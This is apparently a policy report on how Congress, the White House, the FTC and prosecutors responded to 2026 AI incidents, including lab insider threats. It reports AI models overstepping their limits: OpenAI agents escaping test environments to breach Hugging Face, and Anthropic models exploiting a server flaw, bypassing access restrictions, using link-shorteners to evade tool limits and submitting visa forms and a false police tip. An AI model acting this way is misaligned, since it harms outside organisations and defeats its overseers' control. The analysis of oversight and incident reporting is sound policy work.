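The Hugging Face breach was a containment failure, not a theft from a lab. OpenAI's agents took data from a company that hosts other people's models, and OpenAI reported no loss of its own weights or designs. The breach can show whether Congress regulates labs after a serious and widely known incident, but not how officials would react if China stole a model, because no foreign government was involved.

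The incident still has some bearing on theft. A skilled human intruder might have exploited the same weaknesses to get administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The repairs OpenAI promised include tighter control over access to weights and more isolated test environments. A law requiring those repairs would make theft harder, even if its sponsors were thinking only about models escaping.

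### The bills of July to September

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Sponsors or negotiators | Main power or duty | Reported prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Homeland Security could order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models | The breach |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and four others | Developers would undergo audits and report serious incidents | A draft published in June |
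| By September 3 | Bill on companies that sell agents | Sen. Mark Warner (D) | The Federal Trade Commission would create independent bodies to vet them | Not reported |
| September 3 | Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D) and Mike Lawler (R) | NIST would write security standards for organisations that use agents | The breach and similar incidents |
| September 10 | Senate talks, with no bill text | Sens. Amy Klobuchar (D), Ted Cruz (R) and John Thune (R) | Unspecified "guardrails" | An Anthropic researcher's resignation |

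Press reports tied the AI Kill Switch Act closely to the breach. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a power to shut down or restrict risky models "following the 'unprecedented' cyber incident". But two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran had probably begun earlier, and the breach may explain only when they published it. The date is also weak evidence of a link to the breach, because on the same day members of both chambers introduced a bill to let labs share information about distillation, a problem Congress had been discussing since the winter (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

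The kill switch would not have helped Hugging Face much, because an official can order a company to shut down a model only after learning that the model is dangerous, and OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day it noticed the problem. A shutdown order would matter more if a company refused to stop.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is more clearly connected to the breach, but its requirements are weaker. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write standards for checking what agents do, keeping tamper-proof logs and maintaining an inventory of every agent in use. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. That could include the labs, since several sell to the Defense Department. Gottheimer said he wanted companies to be able to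 identify the agents on their networks and know who was behind them. Being able to do so would help a company in Hugging Face's position more than it would restrain a lab testing an unreleased model.

The Senate talks are evidence that other events were moving Congress too. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a Semafor report that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were working on a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections, and said the senators might introduce it the following week. A December survey of the leading proposals does not include the bill.

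Other bills had different causes. Rep. George Whitesides's office announced a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing that research.

The breach also led to an inquiry. On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, told Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent 16 questions for the company to answer by October 1. On September 9, OpenAI had begun urging congressional offices to pass a mandatory national safety law, according to LaCasse. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a company facing a Senate investigation and a growing number of state laws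 also has practical reasons to want a single federal standard that it helped design.

### The House caucus

Twenty-six members of the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no power to make rules, on November 19. Its chairs are Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Moran, a Republican. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the founders cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's later disclosure that its own models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to the announcement, these events had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks".

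Seven founding members are Republicans, which Smalley considered notable because the White House has consistently opposed regulating AI. The caucus plans to arrange briefings by developers, independent experts and officials, and to promote bipartisan bills.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

By early December, three proposals went well beyond the summer's bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of a lab before something goes wrong.

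| Proposal | Protection of weights | Containment | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding standard | No binding standard, but the government could block a model | Required in the July version, including for access to weights |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, introduced December 3) | No specific duty described | Indirect, through approval before release | No specific duty described |
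| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, discussion draft) | No specific duty described | Government testing, safety standards and liability | Required |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered that draft on June 4, more than a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. The draft proposed only studies on the security of weights, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

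The July bill went further. Its requirements grew with the size of the developer and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* counted unauthorised access to weights, their removal, and loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents, so a lab would have had to report a theft of weights as well as an escape. The clause on weights would not have covered the breach of OpenAI's forum, because the hacker who read the forum never reached any weights.

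Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* noted that the July version also gave the government power to suspend a model's development or deployment, and that it took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. It is the closest of the three to a pure disclosure law, but it also lets the government block a model.

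Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not the government, would verify the developer's work. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". But the licence requirement would not obviously have applied to the main model behind the July break-in, since OpenAI never planned to release it. A lab could run such a model on its own servers for months without asking for approval.

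The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with models inside the lab. It would place government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or sell them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and Commerce could require a company to keep a set level of human oversight or limit how quickly its models' abilities grow. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give a company like Hugging Face a firmer basis for a claim. The outline released on November 19 added civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

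Even this proposal leaves a gap, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Testing a model before a company uses it can itself be dangerous if the model can get out of the test environment. The government evaluators might insist on better isolation, and the threat of liability would give the company its own reason to provide it, but much would depend on the standards officials wrote later.

None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, specifically requires protecting model weights from theft, though safety standards under the SAFE AI Act might eventually do so. A lab could probably comply with the main provisions of all three as they stand while remaining at SL2, far below the security level it would need to stop a determined state.

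Timing is another weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Commerce would get its emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, after the decisive events in both forecasts.

### The case for ordinary security and incident reports

Some observers think Congress is preparing for the wrong problem. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argued that the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened because the labs had built faulty test environments, not because the models had outsmarted them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. Thallam suggested that Congress could plausibly require labs to report such incidents.

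OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this. A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who handled the July incident did not understand its importance. Any company that runs an isolated network should treat an unexplained connection to the outside as an emergency, whether a person or a program made it. In its SL3 guidelines, published two years earlier, RAND asked labs to assume that an attacker might be working inside. An agent with access to a lab's internal services is in much the same position as a hostile employee.

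OpenAI drew a different lesson, calling the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls. The models exploited flaws that nobody had previously reported, so keeping software up to date would not have stopped them. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service on July 8, the agents were back on the internet the same day. These facts suggest that a routine checklist would not have been enough, but better isolation and monitoring could still have helped, since they are meant to limit the damage from unknown flaws. Thallam seems right about why the breach lasted so long, but precautions that would have contained these models may not contain stronger ones.

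The argument for mandatory incident reports is that officials would no longer have to rely on companies choosing to tell them. A reporting duty would have mattered in 2023, when OpenAI kept the forum breach private, if it had covered stolen designs as well as weights. It would have mattered less in July 2026, because OpenAI learned on July 20 that its models had entered Hugging Face and told the public the next day. A duty to report confirmed break-ins would have given the government at most one extra day's notice.

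A report would have been more useful in May. For one to arrive then, Congress would have to require labs to report near misses, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that forbids it, and labs would have to recognise them. A duty that broad could send the agency too many reports of trivial events, since agents often probe the limits of their tools. Reporting alone also doesn't fix security weaknesses. After the Colonial attack, TSA needed a second directive to require protections.

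### How much of this the breach caused

Both companies had announced the breach before the first bill appeared, so members of Congress knew about it, and many cited it. Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and the caucus named the Hugging Face breach in its founding announcement.

Some of the proposals address the breach more directly than others. The SAFE AI Act's rules on internal testing and liability address what went wrong in July, and so does the FRONTIER Act's duty to report a loss of control. The Stop Rogue AI Act, however, mostly concerns organisations that use agents, and MONITOR's licensing system concerns models being prepared for public release.

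The FRONTIER Act is the clearest case of a measure that was already under way before the breach. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) traced it to the earlier draft. The breach might still have sped it up. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* noted that seven weeks from a discussion draft to a bill is fast for Congress on any subject. But nothing the sponsors have published shows that they introduced the bill sooner because of the breach, and they would have needed time to turn a draft of nearly 300 pages into a separate bill.

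The breach therefore probably caused the Stop Rogue AI Act and the timing of the AI Kill Switch Act, and it helped create support for the SAFE AI Act and the caucus. That is more legislative activity than any theft from a lab has produced.

The difference probably has a lot to do with who was at fault. After Ding's theft and the distillation campaigns, officials treated the labs as victims and pursued the people and companies responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so there was nobody to punish except OpenAI. Hugging Face had also announced the break-in publicly and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its models were involved, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet as it did with its 2023 breach.

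None of this had become a security mandate by December 4. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The White House preferred voluntary arrangements, including the accord it signed with six companies on September 29. In early September, American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to regulation. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, which should help Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE AI Act's two Democratic sponsors when they reintroduce their proposals. The bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

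## The White House accord and the demand that labs report incidents

On September 29, 2026, while the bills waited in Congress, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a short set of promises about controlling the companies' models. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, and the officials Trump had put in charge of AI told every lab that reporting such incidents was "not optional".

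### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a full page of signatures. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the voluntary commitments of July 2023 but did not sign the accord.

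The fullest account of the text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
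2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The third layer could add the most because it brings in people from outside the company. Its value depends on what the auditors may see and publish, and recent experience is not encouraging. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress about the arrangement in September. Outside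 researchers can publicise some findings, such as risks of catastrophe, but nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing other parts of their work. Painter also testified that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so a lab's internal controls may share some of the faults of the models they monitor.

### No promise about stolen weights

None of the four layers mentions theft. The first layer includes cybersecurity as a dangerous capability a model might have, alongside biology and chemistry. A lab could include protecting its weights in its internal controls, which the auditor would then check, but it could also carry out all four layers fully and still leave its weights easy to steal.

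The 2023 commitments were stricter about theft. Seven companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights and to run programmes against insider threats. Over the next three years, officials learned of the breach of OpenAI's forum, prosecuted Linwei Ding and accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. If thefts pushed the government towards tighter lab security, the second set of promises should have been at least as strict about theft as the first. The signatories may have thought the earlier promises still covered theft, although neither xAI nor Nvidia was among the original seven.

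A more likely explanation is that the people at the White House that day were worried about losing control of AI models. The summit followed suggestions from technology executives that the industry should slow down or risk losing that control, according to webindia123. Mascellino connects the clause on hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had all reached beyond their test environments.

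Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and no penalty for breaking a promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, which is more than the administration had usually conceded.

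### An executive order about a name

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order is separate from the accord, as Compton (2026) makes clear in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, though its timing and title make the two easy to confuse. It instructs federal agencies about vocabulary.

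Trump ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. The order left the existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

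The order therefore requires nothing of the labs, and even the agencies have been slow to follow it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some still used "AI" in early December, although Trump had called anyone who did not use the new term "the enemy". The accord, also signed on September 29, covers the safety of AI models, but it lacks the legal force of the order on terminology and depends on the companies' goodwill.

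### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had applied for visas. The model had filled in the public form on the department's website once in May and nineteen times in August. A department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any department systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, also reported that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press reports that October.

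Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), late on October 9. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

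These were containment failures, and nobody stole anything from Anthropic. The company considered them much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in those cases Claude was taking hacking tests built by a single outside partner. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

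Anthropic has had trouble finding such incidents in its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model did, and found three of the four break-ins. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and reported on September 9 that it had found nothing else as serious. It did not discover the visa applications and the other October cases until late September. Submitting a public form isn't a break-in, which may be why a search for hacking did not find these cases sooner.

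A reporting duty could have achieved little here. More than four months passed between the first visa application and its discovery, but only a week or two between the discovery and the call to the State Department. A rule requiring labs to report whatever they find would have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, the government would have to require labs to watch their models more closely.

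### The demand

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up to put the accord into practice, responded on the day of Anthropic's report. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Three other officials help lead it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

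The Force's leaders told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone its models had harmed. In the statement that Curi and colleagues published in full, the leaders also told the whole industry that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called notification and remediation "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", and warned that they would not tolerate delay.

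Officials told Axios that they were now "mandating" such reports, and the outlet put the word "mandate" in its headline. It added that the administration's approach had been voluntary until then, "at least in name". (The June export order on Anthropic's models had been binding for eighteen days, but it concerned a single company.)

The statement lacks the legal basis and means of enforcement of a security mandate. It cites no statute, regulation or executive order, and as Curi and colleagues pointed out, it does not make clear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. It also omits details that companies would need in order to comply, such as which incidents count, which office should receive the report and how many hours "immediately" allows.

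The reporting duty that President Biden created in October 2023, and that Trump revoked, was much closer to a mandate:

| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | The Force's demand, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | None cited |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | None stated |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above a set amount of computing | "SI companies" |
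| Subject of the reports | Training, protection of weights, test results | Incidents involving the companies' models |
| Past incidents | Not included | Included |

The last row is the one respect in which the new demand is better.

### Whether the accord could supply the missing legal basis

The Force's leaders referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier labs and urged all companies to "honor their obligations". They probably meant the accord. But under the accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of its four layers involves reporting to the government. The October 9 demand therefore went beyond what the companies had signed ten days earlier, and because the accord is only morally binding, it couldn't make the new request a legal duty.

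They might have had another document in mind. The administration has said it reached a framework for safety testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to CyberScoop, but it has not published the agreement, so nobody outside the negotiations can check whether it contains a promise to notify the government. If it does, the demand would have a firmer basis, at least for the companies that agreed to it.

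A lab would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The officials who made it include the head of an agency that can investigate companies and a senior official in a department that buys their products. Anthropic also knew from the June export order how much damage the government could do at short notice. The fictional president in *AI 2027* often uses this kind of pressure to get his way with OpenBrain.

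Pressure is less reliable than law, though. A company that reports late cannot lose a court case over a press statement, and later officials may not care about it. The demand also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, since a company that never looks has nothing to disclose. Anthropic searched its own records, found the incidents and reported them, and the Force responded by publicly describing its models' conduct as "fraudulent". Because there is no penalty for silence, the Force has made disclosure riskier while leaving concealment about as safe as before.

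### The October 15 meeting and the reporting system

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15, six days after it issued the demand, and only then adopted its charter. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If officials had believed on October 9 that they were creating a mandate, this meeting was the obvious time to start writing it. The White House account is more informative than the Axios headline because it describes what officials did after the initial alarm.

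As a result of the meeting, Michael is to build a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This part of the programme bears most directly on theft. If "breaches" includes break-ins at the labs themselves, the system would cover an incident like the one in OpenAI's forum. The October 9 demand was less clear on this. It covered incidents "involving their models", which would surely include a theft of weights but might not include a theft of chip designs like Ding's.

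Much depends on details that had not emerged when the Force met. A voluntary reporting system would mostly collect reports from the companies that already disclose their failures. Its designers will also have to secure it, because attackers would want a central file of every lab's recent breaches and working jailbreaks.

Under the charter, the Force has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Counted from October 15, that period ends on February 12, 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Lab security could fall under the first or third subject but is not listed separately. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a separate working group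 on the accord.

Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, can fine firms and bar people from the business, but a federal agency supervises it and its authority comes from securities law. A body for the labs would need similar backing from Congress before its standards could bind a company that wanted to leave.

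### Two senators ask for standards

Four days after the Force's demand, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for more. They cited the cases in which models had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of companies, other organisations and governments. They also cited recent revelations that OpenAI's staff may have missed hundreds of such incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands", over several months.

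The senators wanted measurable federal standards for AI safety and security. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would do the work. This Commerce Department office appears to be the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The senators also proposed making the centre, the Energy Department and the national laboratories federal test sites, and giving universities and other independent groups a chance to test models. CyberScoop noted that federal testing had so far been voluntary and had aimed to measure what models can do, not to restrict them.

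One of the senators' requests comes close to lab security as RAND defines it. They wrote that the standards should cover the security of the environments where companies develop, train, test and internally use advanced systems, which is where the weights are. The dangers they listed all come from the models, such as agents that escape from tests or exceed their permissions, and they did not mention spies or dishonest employees. A well-isolated training cluster would hinder both kinds of threat, but a standard written with only the models in mind might leave out background checks, guards and locks.

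The letter is not legally binding, but it shows that two senators who follow the subject did not think the Force's statement had settled the matter.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas, which are legally binding, to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

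A company that refuses a subpoena can be taken to court, so these demands are enforceable, unlike the Force's statement. But they only require the company to hand over information, so it can comply fully without improving its security. The FTC is also relying on its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, not on a new rule.

The investigation could still lead to something like a mandate. The FTC has often settled cases about poor data security by having the company accept an order to run a security programme, with penalties for violations. Such an order against Anthropic or OpenAI would bind only that lab, much as a defence contract does. Anthropic has said that the investigation could force changes in how it designs its models.

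The accord's promises might carry some legal weight because the FTC polices deception. A company that publicly promises outside audits and then skips them may have deceived its customers. This would apply only to claims that consumers might rely on. Stolen model weights are a harder case for a consumer protection agency, because the first victim is the lab.

### What prompted the accord and the demand

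Officials knew about the summer's containment failures before they negotiated the accord, because the companies had announced them. The clause on models that hack closely matches those failures, which probably explain it and perhaps the timing of the summit, although the text, as reported in the press, cites none of them. The rest of the accord has broader origins. The administration was already relying on cooperation with the labs in June, when the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days for work on "secure frontier model deployment".

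The evidence that the incident triggered the October demand is much clearer. The Force's leaders had heard from Anthropic that day, named the company in their first sentence, and asked for the notification and repairs that the case seemed to require. No earlier draft of the demand has been found. The incident passes all four tests for a trigger, except that it led to a statement rather than a rule. It is less certain that the incident led to the reporting system, because Michael's assignment may have been part of the plan for the Force before Anthropic called.

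The FTC's investigation began in the summer, so the visa applications cannot have prompted it. The Hugging Face breach may have done so, but the commission has not explained why it began the investigation when it did.

No theft from a lab appears to have prompted any of these measures. The administration seems to have moved from "police yourselves" to "not optional" in ten days because the latest victims included the government. The State Department could identify no damage from the applications, and the same officials had been content with voluntary promises after far more serious intrusions into private companies.

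## The alleged bugging of OpenAI's offices, and how secure the labs are

On October 13, 2026, four days after the Super Intelligence Force told labs to report incidents involving their models, federal prosecutors announced a case against an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. They accused him of hiding a recorder in a room where the company's executives meet. No court has tried the charge, and his lawyer calls the allegations out of character.

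### What prosecutors say happened

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, described it as a $14 Chinese-made development board, the kind of bare circuit board hobbyists use to build gadgets.

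The complaint relies heavily on camera footage and computer records. The footage allegedly shows Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, before September 28, Alfozan allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of its leaders. Between September 24 and 30, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife allegedly asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder", improve "live listening" and encrypt a memory card. The FBI says that person was Alfozan, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026).

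On October 5, after OpenAI had found the recorder, he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found his bag unattended in another room. It held his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. Federal authorities arrested him on October 9.

According to the complaint, executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress, product plans and dealings with the government. RAND had warned that even a brief conversation can give away an algorithmic secret, so a recorder in that room could have been very damaging. It is unclear whether any recording left the building. OpenAI found the device after about two days, but the encryption makes it hard to tell what it recorded. The questions about live listening raise the possibility that it could also transmit sound. If it did, finding the device would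 not have recovered what it had already sent.

If the allegations are true, this was a theft incident even if nothing got out, because an attempt to take a developer's secrets counts.

### The charge and the alleged Saudi link

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They do not have to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets or that he meant to help a foreign government. Less than two months earlier, Linwei Ding's espionage convictions had been thrown out over the question of intent.

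Most of the evidence about Saudi Arabia came out in arguments over whether to keep Alfozan in jail. Prosecutors alleged in an October 18 filing that he was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative there, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The FBI said that he, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported an allegation that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the United States in October.

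These facts are suspicious, but they do not establish espionage. Leavy writes that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and a country trying to build an AI industry would naturally want to hire him. Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, reported that his lawyer told Fortune the ticket was prepaid and the arrest was a surprise. Alfozan's LinkedIn profile listed him as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi investment firm, so he could have had a commercial motive. Prosecutors left the motive open, arguing in their October filing that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

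A later allegation is more serious for OpenAI. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reported on November 24 that prosecutors say the employee uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. If so, OpenAI may have lost documents as well as whatever the recorder picked up. At that point, he still appeared to face only the interception charge.

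On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would flee. On November 24, Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC, the defence motion that led to the ruling said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" and that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over. Alfozan was to put up $500,000, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He would also wear an ankle monitor.

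The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. A bail ruling mainly concerns whether a defendant will return to court, so it does not clear him. "No new evidence" is also narrower than "no evidence", and it does not refute the October allegations. Even so, more than six weeks after the arrest, the theory that a foreign state was behind the recorder was weaker in court than in the first headlines.

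### How officials responded

In the Justice Department's announcement, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the case underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". He praised President Trump for creating the Force and promised that the intelligence agencies would protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Al-Monitor pointed out that the complaint did not allege spying, so Clayton went further than the prosecutors had in court.

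FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the US attorney in San Francisco promised to prosecute people who steal it. None of the three officials proposed in these statements that labs vet their staff, restrict access to their offices or change anything else. Officials had responded similarly to Ding's arrest in March 2024.

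Clayton had a chance to propose something when the Force met two days after the announcement, but according to the White House, the Force discussed no new laws or rules. The early-warning system it commissioned might eventually cover a bugged conference room, though the demand of October 9 probably would not.

People outside the government drew a more practical lesson. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information. On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in Just Security that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". They addressed their proposals, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to the president rather than Congress. Their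 argument is good evidence that, seven weeks after the arrest, American labs were still largely deciding for themselves how well to protect their secrets, because it would have made little sense if the government had already taken on that responsibility.

### What the labs did by themselves

AI labs have been hiring former counterintelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 24, which found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones.

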